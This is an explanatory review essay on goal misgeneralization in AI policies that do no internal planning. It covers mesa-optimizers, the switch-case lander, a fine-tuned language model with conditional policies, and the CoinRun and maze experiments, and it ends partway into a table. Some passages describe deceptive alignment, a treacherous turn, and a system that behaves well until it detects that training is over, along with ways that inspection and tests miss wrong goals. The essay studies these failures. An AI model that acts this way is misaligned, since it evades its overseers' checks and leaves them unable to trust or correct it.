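# Hazards from misgeneralized AI policies that do no internal planning

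## What does it mean to act without planning?

Engineers train most modern AI systems with an algorithm that adjusts a large set of numbers, the system's weights, until the system scores well on examples or in trial runs. The result is a policy, a learned rule that turns what the system observes into what it does. Sometimes a policy remains skilled in conditions unlike those of its training, but the skill serves a goal its designers did not intend. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

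In arguments about dangerous AI, people often assume that the system predicts what its actions will lead to and picks the actions that serve its goal. Whether a system could do serious harm without making such predictions depends partly on what counts as planning, and researchers use that word for several different things.

### Policies, rewards and models

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system learns from the scores its actions receive. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the standard setup. An agent, such as a robot's controller or a game-playing program, keeps an internal state z. Its policy, written π, maps that state to an action: a = π(z). The environment responds with a new observation, the agent updates its state, and the loop repeats. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, and training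 aims to maximize the policy's expected total reward. The expected total reward from a given point onwards is called that point's value.

This definition does not restrict how π computes an action. The policy could be a table with one row per situation, a neural network, or a program that spends a minute searching through possible futures.

A model of the environment is anything that predicts what will happen after the agent takes a given action. Model-free training uses no explicit model and adjusts the policy, or estimates of value, directly from experience, so that actions that went better than expected become more likely.

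From here on, a system plans if it represents the consequences of candidate actions and its choice depends on comparing them. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found planning inside an agent produced by model-free training. They define planning in nearly the same way. The agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. They deliberately drop the older requirement of an explicit world model.

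Prediction alone doesn't meet the criterion. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) calls a world model descriptive because it approximates what would follow from an action, and a planner normative because it chooses the action. Video models and forecasting simulators are world models with no planner attached. A world model can also predict well but be of little use to a planner because its forecasts barely change when the action does. This can happen because ordinary training measures prediction error only for the action recorded in the data, as *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) points out.

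### A stored value and a changed outcome

To illustrate the other half of the criterion, suppose an agent repeatedly comes to the same fork. Model-free training has left it with two cached values, 8 for going left and 5 for going right, so it goes left. Then going left starts to yield −10.

A planner holds a different kind of information: left leads to this place, and this place is worth so much. Once its model includes the change, it compares −10 with 5 and goes right at the very next decision, without one bad trip. The cached 8 contains nothing about what lies to the left. It can change only through fresh experience, by a rule such as

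new value = old value + α × (outcome − old value),

where α is the learning rate. With α = 0.1, the first visit lowers the value from 8 to 6.2 and the second lowers it to 4.58. That is below 5, so the agent switches after 2 visits. With α = 0.01 it takes 19, at a total cost of −190. (After n visits the value is −10 + 18(1 − α)ⁿ, which drops below 5 once (1 − α)ⁿ is less than 5/6.) With frozen weights α is zero, and the agent goes left for ever.

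A planner whose model is out of date makes the same mistake, but it can change its decision if it learns of the change by any route, including being told. Saying that a frozen policy will repeat the mistake "for ever" also assumes that the fork still looks the same. The policy can respond to a warning sign if it learned in training to respond to such signs.

Psychologists have run a version of this on rats, and Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) use the results in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* to distinguish the two kinds of control. Hungry rats learn to press a lever and then enter a food magazine for a pellet. The experimenters then make the pellet unappealing by feeding the rats their fill of it or pairing it with illness. Finally, they give the rats the lever again but deliver no food, so the rats cannot learn anything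 new from the outcome. Rats with moderate training press much less, but rats trained extensively with one lever and one kind of food keep pressing. Daw and colleagues explain the reduced pressing by tree search, which works out consequences step by step, and the continued pressing by cached values. However, rats that had learned two actions for two different foods stayed sensitive to the change even after long training.

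This is a good test because the experimenters change the value of an outcome without letting the animal take the action and experience the result. Unlike a cache, a planner can respond to that change.

### Training, search and consequences

Someone who says that an AI system "doesn't plan" may mean that its training used no model of the environment, that it runs without search, or that it doesn't represent the consequences of its actions. Only the last of these rules out planning.

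How a system was trained does not determine whether it plans when it acts. Bush and colleagues' agent was trained without a model and plans anyway. Conversely, *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes training a reactive policy on futures simulated by a world model. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) names two uses of a model. In decision-time planning, the agent consults the model while choosing an action. In background planning, the agent uses the model to improve itself while not interacting with the real environment. An agent that uses only background planning may have learned everything through planning and still act without planning.

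"Runs without search" usually means that nobody attached a search program to the network, which is easy to check by reading the code. But finding out what the network's own layers compute takes experiments on its internals.

### Tables, thermostats, chess players and written plans

A lookup table that lists an action for each situation does not plan, however those actions were chosen. For example, someone could plan for tic-tac-toe in advance by searching the whole game and writing down the best move for each position. They could then play perfectly by reading from the list, without planning during the game.

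A thermostat compares the present temperature with a target and switches the heating accordingly, but it never compares the result of heating with the result of not heating. It relies on feedback, keeping the heating on if the room is still cold.

In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski argues that people use "optimization" for two different kinds of process. A selection process, such as the search algorithm simulated annealing, can try many options, get an evaluation of each, and output the best. Only the final output matters. A control process gets one path through the world, and every step matters. Demski's examples include a thermostat and, mainly, a heat-seeking missile. The missile may even track its target with a simple world model, but it probably steers by formula, without searching over alternatives. Plants are also controllers, and they achieve complicated ends without a target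 written down anywhere. A chess program is a controller that runs a selection process internally.

Selection is not quite the same as planning, however. Natural selection operates on enormous numbers of real organisms without any prediction of how they will fare. John Wentworth's *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* illustrates the difference with the task of finding which rock in a pile is the heaviest without outweighing a reference rock. One can compare the real rocks on a balance, or weigh them all first and run the same algorithm in a spreadsheet. Planning corresponds to the spreadsheet method, because it compares representations of outcomes before anything happens in the world.

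Game-playing networks are harder to classify. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained feed-forward networks on positions from 10 million chess games, labelled by the search-based engine Stockfish 16. Each network passes a position once through a fixed stack of layers and outputs a prediction. The largest reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on the site Lichess, which is grandmaster level, with no explicit search during play.

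Ruoss and colleagues built three kinds of chess player. The first plays the move it predicts Stockfish would most probably choose. The second scores every legal move and plays the highest-scoring one, much as the agent at the fork compares 8 with 5. The third applies each legal move to the board, uses the network to rate each resulting position, and picks the move that leaves the opponent worst off. By the criterion, this third player is a planner, because it represents the consequences of its candidate moves and compares them. It looks only one move ahead, however, and Ruoss and colleagues count it among their searchless players.

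In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) looked inside the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine that normally combines its network with tree search. They removed the search and found that in certain positions the network alone represents future moves. This looks like planning, even though the system runs without search.

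*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) collected 8,648 puzzle positions in which the network's middle layers had the right move but the final output did not. The network still looked ahead normally in these positions, representing future moves that affected the probability of the right move. But the last layers favoured safe, quiet play and overrode the right move. Steering the network away from that preference let it solve 71.7% of the puzzles.

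*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in another Leela network, which processes different candidate moves along largely parallel internal pathways. In one position, the network gave a checkmating queen move a probability of 28.8% and a weaker pawn capture 35.8%. Reliably looking one move ahead would have been enough to choose the checkmate. In cases like these, the network represents the consequences of moves, but they do not decide its choice. It therefore seems better to ask whether, and how far, a given decision came from planning than to sort whole systems into planners and non-planners.

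A critic is a learned estimate of future reward. In one common arrangement, the critic only helps train a separate policy, the actor, and plays no part in choosing actions afterwards, so it cannot make the running system a planner. The agent at the fork is more debatable because it chooses by comparing its critic's estimates. It still seems right to classify it as a non-planner, because its estimates are cached values, which Daw and colleagues describe as "divorced from the outcomes themselves". An estimate of "8" gives the amount of reward to expect but not what will happen, and a known change in the outcome does not alter it. Where to draw this line is a choice. One could fairly argue that "8" represents a consequence because it is a prediction about the future, but that definition would classify many simple learners as planners. If the system also has a model that predicts which state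 each action leads to, the same critic becomes part of a planner, as in Ruoss and colleagues' one-move player.

The last case is a language model that writes a plan. The model produces text in small pieces, using one pass through the network for each, and every piece becomes input to the next pass. The reasoning it writes before answering or acting is its chain of thought. If the model lists options there, forecasts how each would turn out, and then takes the option with the best forecast, the whole process is planning, even if no single pass includes any planning.

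A written plan isn't enough to show that a model planned. "Back up the database, then run the update" may be a recipe the model learned from thousands of similar documents and repeated without considering alternatives. Or the text may have no effect on what the model does, and it would have taken the same action whatever the text said. An experimenter can investigate this by rewriting the forecast in the text so that the favoured option fails, then seeing whether the action changes.

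### Stored answers and fresh ones

The tic-tac-toe table and the chess networks both reuse the results of optimization done earlier. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) describes this approach in general terms. Let x be a situation, y a possible answer, and f(y; x) a measure of how bad that answer is in that situation. A system can search for the y that minimizes f each time it meets a new x, or it can use a model ŷ(x) trained to map situations straight to answers. A fully amortized model, in Amos's terms, does not access f when it runs. "Amortized" here means that the computation used for optimizing is spread over many later uses. In one case, the trained model took 0.4 milliseconds to answer a batch of 1,024 problems that took 8 seconds to solve from scratch to the same quality. An amortized policy stores the results of past optimization and recalls them in one pass.

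Beren Millidge brought this distinction into AI safety in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. A direct optimizer computes its response to each situation as it arises, as tree search does, and with enough computing power its behaviour can diverge arbitrarily far from anything it did before. An amortized optimizer generalizes from solutions it saw in training, so its behaviour in new situations depends on how well the learned function extends to them. Many systems combine the two. The Go program AlphaGo uses a neural network's quick estimates to guide its search, and people seem to switch between habit and deliberation depending on the task.

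Millidge pairs amortized optimization with model-free methods and direct optimization with model-based ones. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it conflates how a system learned with what it does when it acts. Millidge acknowledges that the best way to produce good answers in one pass might be to do some direct optimization within that pass, but judges this hard for networks with a fixed number of layers and no loops. The Leela results suggest that such networks can perform at least a few moves of look-ahead.

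### Mesa-optimizers, and why search looked like the danger

A direct optimizer that arises inside a trained network without anyone having designed it is called a mesa-optimizer. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The training algorithm that produces a mesa-optimizer is the base optimizer, and the two may have different objectives.

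A system's behaviour doesn't settle whether it is an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did the optimizing. Hubinger and colleagues say that a purely tabular model can never be a mesa-optimizer.

Why would training produce such a thing? They offer a toy model. Suppose the environment contains N kinds of situation, each needing its own policy. Training can supply a total amount P of optimization, and must spend f(x) of it to produce a system that does an amount x for itself whenever it acts. Each situation then benefits from

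(P − f(x))/N + x.

As N grows, the first term approaches zero because training effort is divided among all the situations, while x applies in full to each one. Varied environments should therefore favour search. Hubinger and colleagues thought that most models of their day were probably "highly-tuned heuristics", but that a plain network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to do something like tree search internally. The later chess work partly supports this. Such networks do play well, and at least one looks ahead, though not reliably.

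They had several reasons for thinking search was dangerous. An optimizer pursuing its objective strongly may take extreme actions that nobody meant it to consider. Because it selects its outputs for one objective, its behaviour should look like a coherent attempt to move the world in some direction, unlike a bottle cap's. It can also adjust to a new situation at once, so it may stay capable outside its training conditions while pursuing the wrong thing. And a sufficiently capable optimizer might work out what its trainers reward and behave well as long as that served its own objective, which they call deceptive alignment.

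Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the link between search and coherent goals is an assumption. Their underlying concern is optimization towards "some coherent but unsafe objective", and they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that. Demski objects that their definition leaves out control processes, which "isn't obviously right". A learned policy could steer the world powerfully without any internal search, in the way a plant or a thermostat does. Demski thinks such a policy might still be severely misaligned, though not through a planned treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to stop.

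## Why might a policy without internal search be dangerous?

Demski's suspicion about control processes becomes a definite argument in four steps.

1. A policy can stay competent in new conditions without searching over its options.
2. In training, the intended goal usually goes along with several proxies, and the training results do not settle which of these the policy responds to.
3. When the proxy and the goal later come apart, the policy's competence takes it to the proxy.
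4. A policy can therefore bring about a harmful outcome skilfully without ever representing that outcome.

A policy can handle modest kinds of novelty without internal search. A thermostat still works when a window is unexpectedly open, because it keeps reacting to the temperature it measures. Chess networks without a search program play well in positions that were not in their training data. Most of the disagreement is about how much novelty such policies can handle.

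On the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the paper on mesa-optimizers, illustrated the second step with mazes. Each small training maze has a green arrow at its exit, and the system earns reward for reaching the exit. The later mazes are larger, with the arrow somewhere in the middle. There the system might get lost, which would be a capability failure. It might also go to the exit, as intended, or navigate expertly to the arrow.

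Suppose one policy heads for the exit of a maze, and another uses the same method to head for an arrow. If the arrow is at the exit in every training maze, both policies take the same actions and collect the same reward, so no amount of training in those mazes favours either. Which policy emerges depends on the training method's inductive bias, its tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. Hubinger said that researchers don't understand these biases well.

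Further training in the new mazes would distinguish the two policies, but only after the system had acted in one of those mazes. Hubinger made this point about systems that never stop learning. Each new situation is a small deployment, and correcting the system afterwards helps only if its first mistake was recoverable.

Hubinger and colleagues used a similar example in 2019. An agent earns reward for reaching doors, and all the doors in training are red. In a later maze, the doors are blue and other objects are red, and the agent may reliably navigate to the red objects. They used this example to illustrate a mesa-optimizer with the wrong objective. But the agent need not search to behave this way, and the researcher Matthew Barnett wrote two posts about that gap.

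### The switch-case agent and the lunar lander

Barnett argued in his first post that "mesa-optimizer" is too narrow a category. Hubinger and colleagues treat humans as an example of mesa-optimizers, but Barnett doubted that people fit the definition, since most human behaviour doesn't come from scoring options against an explicit objective. The definition also leaves out a small network that collects keys in a maze game by heading for the nearest one, even when its designers no longer want keys. He preferred to talk about malign generalization, in which a deployed system causes something so bad that its makers would rather it had failed completely.

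Wei Dai, another participant in these debates, asked for a realistic case that involved no mesa-optimizer. Barnett admitted that he hadn't properly argued for one. His second post was an attempt to supply it, and it starts from an agent with this structure:

```
repeat forever:
    state = classify(observation)
    if state is 1: carry out action sequence 1
    if state is 2: carry out action sequence 2
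    ...
```

Programmers call this kind of branching a switch statement, so Barnett called the system a switch-case agent. It recognizes a situation and runs the matching response without ranking actions.

He then imagined training such an agent to land a simulated spacecraft. What makes a patch of ground a landing pad is that it lies between two flags, and the agent earns reward for landing there. But in training every pad is also red, and the agent's observations include the colour. It could end up with rules like these:

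| Position of the red ground | Left thruster | Right thruster |
|---|---|---|
| To the left | 45% | 50% |
| To the right | 50% | 45% |
| Directly below | 35% | 35% |

On the real mission the pad is blue and a nearby crater happens to be red. The lander steers itself competently into the crater.

The three rules work wherever the red patch is, because the lander keeps correcting its course as it descends. This makes it somewhat competent even in places it has never seen. But the rules include no prediction of touching down and no estimate of its value. If the crater turned out to be full of soft dust, a planner that learned this could change course, but the lander would fire its thrusters exactly as before.

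Barnett wrote that this could end "catastrophically", but conceded in a note that the word might be too strong, since the craft lands safely in the crater. Readers who find it too strong could instead picture a lunar vehicle that drives into the red crater when it would have been better to stop in confusion and wait for instructions.

By Barnett's standard, malign generalization has to be worse than complete failure. Whether a skilled but misdirected policy is more dangerous than a broken one therefore depends on what happens if the system does nothing. A lander whose controls fail completely during descent will probably crash, so a gentle landing in the wrong place is better. A parked vehicle whose controls fail is merely useless, so in that case the skilled but misdirected policy is worse.

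The toy example also shows where such a failure gets its skill. *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution* quotes an argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that a malign failure has to use the model's intelligence, and that training makes only the parts it exercises intelligent. A malign failure must therefore use parts of the model that were active in training, but under different conditions. The lander fits this argument, since it practised steering towards red ground thousands of times in training and uses the same skill in the crater case.

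### A language model made of conditional policies

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a modern relative of the switch-case agent. Their starting point is a model that behaves like a mixture of fixed policies:

π(y|x) = w₁π₁(y|x) + w₂π₂(y|x) + …

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and the weights w add up to 1. Let rᵢ be the average reward that policy i earns on the training tasks, and R the average for the whole mixture. Reinforcement learning can then improve the score just by shifting weight between policies. If each weight is a softmax of an adjustable number ηᵢ (so that wᵢ is proportional to e to the power ηᵢ), gradient ascent changes ηᵢ at the rate

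wᵢ(rᵢ − R).

Policies with above-average training reward gain weight and the others lose it, until only those with the highest reward remain. If two policies tie for the highest reward, the one that started with more weight extends its lead. The formula doesn't take into account how any policy would behave on other tasks.

To test this, Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, Gemma 3 1B Instruct, on 1,500 short transcripts of multiple-choice questions. Each question carried the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". In half the transcripts, a character called Alice answered correctly under label A and refused under label B. In the other half, a character called Bob did the reverse. The resulting model answered as Alice or Bob about equally often. The researchers then rewarded it for correct answers to questions with label A only.

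The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on the same questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A and fell from 0.40 to zero under label B. Training on label B had the opposite effect. So training had changed which response a label triggered, without removing the model's ability to answer.

Barzdukas and colleagues also ran a version in which the unhelpful character gives the letter after the correct one instead of refusing. To do that reliably, a model has to work out the correct answer first, so this version is closer to the lander than refusal, which is hardly a skilled pursuit of the wrong goal. Training on one label again damaged performance on the other.

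They also tried training in rounds, using questions marked with a year. After training on 2025 tasks, the model still underperformed on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks fixed its performance on those but not on 2027 tasks. This result shows Hubinger's point about continual learning in a working model, since each correction comes after a failure and the model fails again the next year.

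Barzdukas and colleagues offer this artificial example as an existence proof. They established that reward on the training tasks can go up while performance on identical tasks elsewhere collapses, and that this doesn't require the model to forecast anything. But they wrote the conditional behaviour into the model themselves and gave it explicit labels to respond to, so the example isn't evidence of how often ordinary training produces anything similar.

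### Is this optimization under another name?

Hubinger replied to Barnett that a switch-case agent is just an optimizer whose objective changes from case to case. Barnett answered with the example of someone told to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. Saying that this person maximizes the probability of being a doctor in heads-worlds and a lawyer in tails-worlds seems a strange way to describe following an instruction. With enough special cases, one could describe a pocket calculator as maximizing the probability of displaying whatever its program displays.

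The 2019 paper partly supports Barnett here. Hubinger and colleagues note that any object has a behavioural objective, meaning the objective it appears to pursue. A bottle cap's might assign 1 to whatever the bottle cap does and 0 to anything else, and they call this objective neither interesting nor useful to know.

The lander differs somewhat from the bottle cap because a short description, "it goes to red ground", correctly predicts what will happen when someone moves the red patch. It is therefore reasonable to say the lander has a goal in this limited sense. This doesn't imply that the lander compares options, and calling it an optimizer would not prevent it from landing in the crater.

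Another objection is that talk of the lander's goals is anthropomorphic. Barnett first described the agent as "mistaken" about where the pad is, then pointed out that it had located the red ground correctly and that one could equally say it has a goal contrary to ours. A commenter replied that if both descriptions work equally well, perhaps both come from treating the agent as a person.

That seems right, but the four-step argument doesn't depend on either description. It requires only that the craft reliably ends up at red ground when red ground and pads are in different places. The choice of words does matter for predicting what would fix the problem. Better information about where the red ground is would only make the lander hit the crater more accurately, but people who think of the lander as mistaken may expect it to correct itself as it learns more about the Moon.

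### Does serious danger need search after all?

In his other reply, Hubinger granted that toy examples like the lander are possible, but thought that capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk would still require optimization. He was fairly uncertain about this. *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* attributes to him the related assumption that the most important catastrophic behaviour comes from misaligned objectives.

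One reason to agree with him is that a policy without internal search cannot plan a way around unfamiliar obstacles. If boulders ringed the red crater, the lander would fly into them, because none of its rules cover boulders. A planner with the goal of reaching red ground could look for a way around. A policy without search has ready responses only to the kinds of obstacle its training prepared it for, and anything that does large-scale damage will presumably meet other kinds, including people trying to stop it.

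Barnett's second post had already addressed the worry that only agents with internal search could be competent enough to cause a catastrophe. He argued that the branches of a switch-case agent can be arbitrarily sophisticated, and could include subroutines that prove theorems or find the fastest route to Paris. A commenter objected that finding the fastest route involves search. Barnett agreed, but said that the route-finder does its job correctly and the failure is in the outer rule that called it in the wrong situation.

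This reply is a larger concession than Barnett acknowledged. An agent that calls a route-finder compares the consequences of different routes, so it plans part of the time and is no longer an example of a capable agent without search. The example does support the weaker claim that a system can plan faultlessly and still be misdirected by a part that doesn't plan.

The weaker claim is still useful, because real systems are likely to be mixtures. *Context-dependent consequentialism* describes a system that looks ahead to choose its chess moves but tells jokes by repeating ones it has heard, without considering their effect. But mixtures also support the opposing argument. In the discussion of Barnett's first post, a commenter imagined three prisoners. One thinks only about escape, one never thinks about it, and one lives like the second but plans an escape for an hour a day. For the prison's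 architect, the third is nearly as much trouble as the first. If a little planning is enough to make a system dangerous, showing that most of its behaviour is habit is not very reassuring.

Hubinger's favourite example of a policy without internal search is OpenAI Five, which played the team strategy game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level. On the AXRP podcast, he guessed that it was mostly a "grab bag of heuristics". It still clearly looked from the outside as though it was trying to win. Training had selected each heuristic for helping to win, which is enough to produce that appearance.

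The interviewer, Daniel Filan, then asked whether a huge table that stored everything a dangerous optimizer would do might be just as dangerous as the optimizer. Hubinger thought that training was very unlikely to find one. The table would also have to store the right responses to conditions that never came up in training. This is a good argument against tables, but heuristics can be much more compact. The lander's three rules cover every possible position of the red patch without listing any of them. It is unclear whether similarly compact rules exist for tasks much harder than drifting towards a colour.

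### The fixed-compute argument

Even if searching policies are more capable, training might not produce them. Hubinger and colleagues expected that it would, partly because training tends to favour simple solutions and search is compact. For example, "look for a path through the maze" is shorter than a list of every turn in every maze.

Ivan Vendrov disputes this in his 2022 post *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*. He says the compactness argument measures simplicity by the length of a program (its Kolmogorov complexity), which ignores how long the program takes to run. Bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it happens to be in order, may be the shortest sorting program, but it would practically never finish sorting a long list.

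Engineers fix the amount of computation a neural network can use before training it, then look for the weights that use it best. As an illustration, Vendrov gives a network 50 sequential steps, each with 100 million multiplications and additions, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Suppose that forecasting and scoring one option takes five steps. A network that evaluated options one at a time would use all 50 steps on ten options. It could evaluate several side by side, as one of the Leela chess networks does with candidate moves, but each would get a smaller share of the network. Either way, search uses resources that could have gone into a better direct response. Vendrov concludes that training might well produce "a diffuse bundle of heuristics" instead.

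Hubinger and colleagues had similarly expected a penalty on running time to discourage mesa-optimizers, because training would then work out useful heuristics in advance. On AXRP, Hubinger agreed that pressure for speed works against search, but expected future training to select for short descriptions far more than for speed. Vendrov's point is slightly different, since ordinary training doesn't reward a network for finishing early. The network has a fixed amount of computation, and search has to be a better use of it than the alternatives.

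He adds several caveats. His argument covers only search, so training could still produce control processes that represent outcomes and steer towards them, as a thermostat does with a target temperature. Some tasks, such as solving randomly generated mazes, have so few regularities that searching works better than any shortcut. Evolution did produce creatures that search, but it had to encode their designs in a small genome. Future training methods might impose a similar bottleneck and so favour compact solutions such as search.

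John Wentworth gave two more reasons to expect search. Some heuristics are useful for a very wide range of problems, and search is recursive, since solving a problem involves solving subproblems. He and Vendrov also meant different things by "search". Vendrov counts a process as search to the extent that it evaluates many candidates before returning the best, so he thinks a person who solves a hard problem by analogy, considering perhaps a few dozen possibilities, is not doing much searching. Wentworth counts any general method that takes in a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it, and he sees listing candidates as just the crudest such method. A network could easily lack Vendrov's kind of search and have Wentworth's, which is the kind that matters for Hubinger's claim about robust capabilities.

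Other commenters objected that humans owe their achievements to search. One argued that no bundle of heuristics could invent the steam engine without generations of trial and error. Vendrov credited culture instead, since language and imitation let people accumulate knowledge over centuries. Both explanations can be true, since individuals still had to come up with inventions such as the separate condenser. Vendrov's better example is AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II at a very high level and, he thinks, probably doesn't evaluate many possibilities before it acts. He was less sure about the policy network of AlphaZero, a chess and Go program, because that network is trained to imitate the results of a search. A commenter was certain that this network searches. Later research found look-ahead in the network of Leela, which follows AlphaZero's design, and this supports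 the commenter's view, at least for some positions.

The argument is also weaker for systems that can write down intermediate results. Hubinger and colleagues observed that a system able to save and recall information has far more time to finish a computation, which makes optimization easier to learn. For example, each pass through a language model performs a fixed amount of computation, but a model that reasons in text can make thousands of passes before it acts.

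Vendrov found his conclusion mildly comforting because his intuition is that, for a given level of ability, searching systems are more brittle and more likely to misgeneralize catastrophically than controllers. He thinks both could be lethal if they were capable enough. So someone can accept his argument about what training produces and still hold that the worst dangers come from search. Evidence about particular harms is needed to determine whether the damage a heuristic policy can do is limited.

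### Looking for an objective that isn't there

If a dangerous system contains a search process and an explicit objective, engineers can try to find the objective inside the network, read it, and check that it is the right one. Barnett worried that this method would fail on a switch-case agent. An inspector who opened up the lander would find three rules about thrusters and no objective, and might wrongly conclude that it had no misaligned goal.

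Hubinger was more concerned about a system whose objective and optimization keep altering each other, possibly many layers deep, than about a fixed switch statement, which he thought would be easy to interpret. He is surely right about a switch statement with three rules. But Barnett had in mind complicated conditions, nested and repeated in loops, and an inspector might read every condition without seeing what behavior they produce together.

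An inspector could misread even a program that does search. On AXRP, Filan described a maze program that finds the shortest path using a variable called "my_utility", which stands for the longest path, and another called "my_maximizer", which minimizes. Someone who could read the variable names but not how the program uses them would get its objective backwards. *Searching for Search* raises the more basic difficulty that researchers don't have a clear idea of what search is, or of which algorithms to expect neural networks to learn.

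Some researchers therefore prefer to define the problem by what a system does. One of them, Rohin Shah, thought it very unlikely that most powerful AI systems would be optimizers in the sense used in Hubinger's 2019 paper. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which he wrote with colleagues, defines goal misgeneralization without the 2019 paper's assumptions about internal structure. One of Hubinger's co-authors agreed that the talk of optimizers had been too specific, but wanted to keep the idea that a system's goals can differ from its reward. He suspected that solutions would have to come from some definite view of how agents work inside.

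Engineers can test how a system behaves instead of looking for an objective. They can paint some training pads blue, or move the green arrow away from the exit, and see where the system goes. These tests catch only the proxies that somebody thinks of. Hubinger warned that testing could also fail against a deceptively aligned system, which would look for signs that training was over before it misbehaved. A heuristic policy does not plan like this, but it can still pass the tests and fail afterwards if its responses depend on a feature that all the tests share, as the language model's answers depended on a label.

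## Have model-free learners competently pursued the wrong goal?

Barnett's lander and Hubinger's maze with the green arrow were thought experiments. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022) gave the first demonstrations in trained systems. They trained neural networks to play simple video games, then changed one thing about each game. The networks still played skilfully but pursued the wrong goal.

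The games come from Procgen, a collection whose levels are continually generated by a program, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a few. Each agent was a feed-forward network, like the chess networks. It turned the current screen image into a probability for each action and had no memory of earlier images.

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common model-free method, typically for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels. After the agent has played for a while, PPO raises the probability of actions that turned out better than a critic had estimated and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse. It also limits the size of each update. With their settings, an update gives no further incentive to raise a good action's probability once it has risen by a fifth.

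Model-free training can produce an agent that plans, as it did for Bush and colleagues, so the experiments show how the agents behaved but not whether they planned internally.

### Coins, cheese and keys

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so going right earned exactly the same reward as going to the coin. When Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and reached the far end, but it generally ignored the coin on the way.

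This failure can be hard to see from the score alone, because an agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A crude program that moved right at every step, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small lead could easily come from its skill at staying alive. In one level it reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin visible behind it.

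Shah et al.'s *Goal Misgeneralization* also reproduced the result, using a different learning algorithm and a network that did have a memory. Making the coin invisible barely changed the agent's reward. The failure therefore doesn't seem to be specific to one training set-up.

Langosco and colleagues' first maze experiment resembles Hubinger's example. They trained a simulated mouse to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of the maze. When they put the cheese somewhere else, the mouse navigated to the top right corner and ignored the cheese.

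In the second maze experiment, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so it could not rely on position. In test mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where the only path to the gem crossed the line). Whether this was a mistake depends on what the designers wanted. If they wanted the agent to find lines, it misgeneralized, but nothing in its training distinguished "find yellow things" from "find lines".

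The last game, Keys and Chests, was Barnett's idea. The agent earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The test levels reversed that ratio. The agent still usually collected all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it needed only half of them and the detour delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

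In this game, collecting keys (the proxy) is a means to opening chests (the intended goal). A planner that wanted open chests would stop collecting keys once it had enough, because it could foresee that more would make no difference. An agent that had simply learned to approach keys would keep collecting them, but so would a planner that valued keys for their own sake, so we can't tell from the behaviour which kind of agent this was.

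Langosco and colleagues give two conditions that they consider necessary for such failures:

1. Training has to be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that survive a change of conditions. Otherwise it tends to memorize action sequences, which simply break when something changes.
2. Some proxy has to go along with the intended goal in training and come apart from it later.

An agent that meets both conditions may still learn the intended goal, depending on the inductive bias of the network and the algorithm. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour proxies that are simpler to detect than the real goal, or that come up more often. Keys come up more often, because an agent short of keys picks one up before each chest it opens.

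The reward function was correct in all these games. It rewarded coins, cheese, yellow lines and open chests, and the agents scored worse on it when they misgeneralized. In reward hacking, by contrast, a system scores well on a reward that fails to capture what its designers wanted.

### How to tell a wrong goal from a broken agent

An agent that runs past a coin might be pursuing something else or just malfunctioning. To make the distinction precise, Langosco and colleagues borrowed a test of whether a path is better explained by an "agent" trying to reach some goal or by a "device" following a fixed rule for reacting to what is in front of it.

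Write τ for the path, R for a possible goal and d for a possible device. Each explanation is a mixture, which averages over everything the agent or device might have been:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × prior(R), summed over goals

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × prior(d), summed over devices

When the reward is low, the policy has misgeneralized its goal if the agent mixture gives the path a higher probability than the device mixture does, and it has had a capability failure if the device mixture gives the higher probability.

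The test used a grid of 20 by 20 squares. Any accessible square could be the goal, and the agent mixture allowed for various amounts of random error on the way there. A device's only input was the kind of square it was facing (empty, wall, start or goal), and it had a set response to each. The results below are negative log probabilities, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Type of path | Agent mixture | Device mixture | Probability that it is an agent |
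|---|---|---|---|
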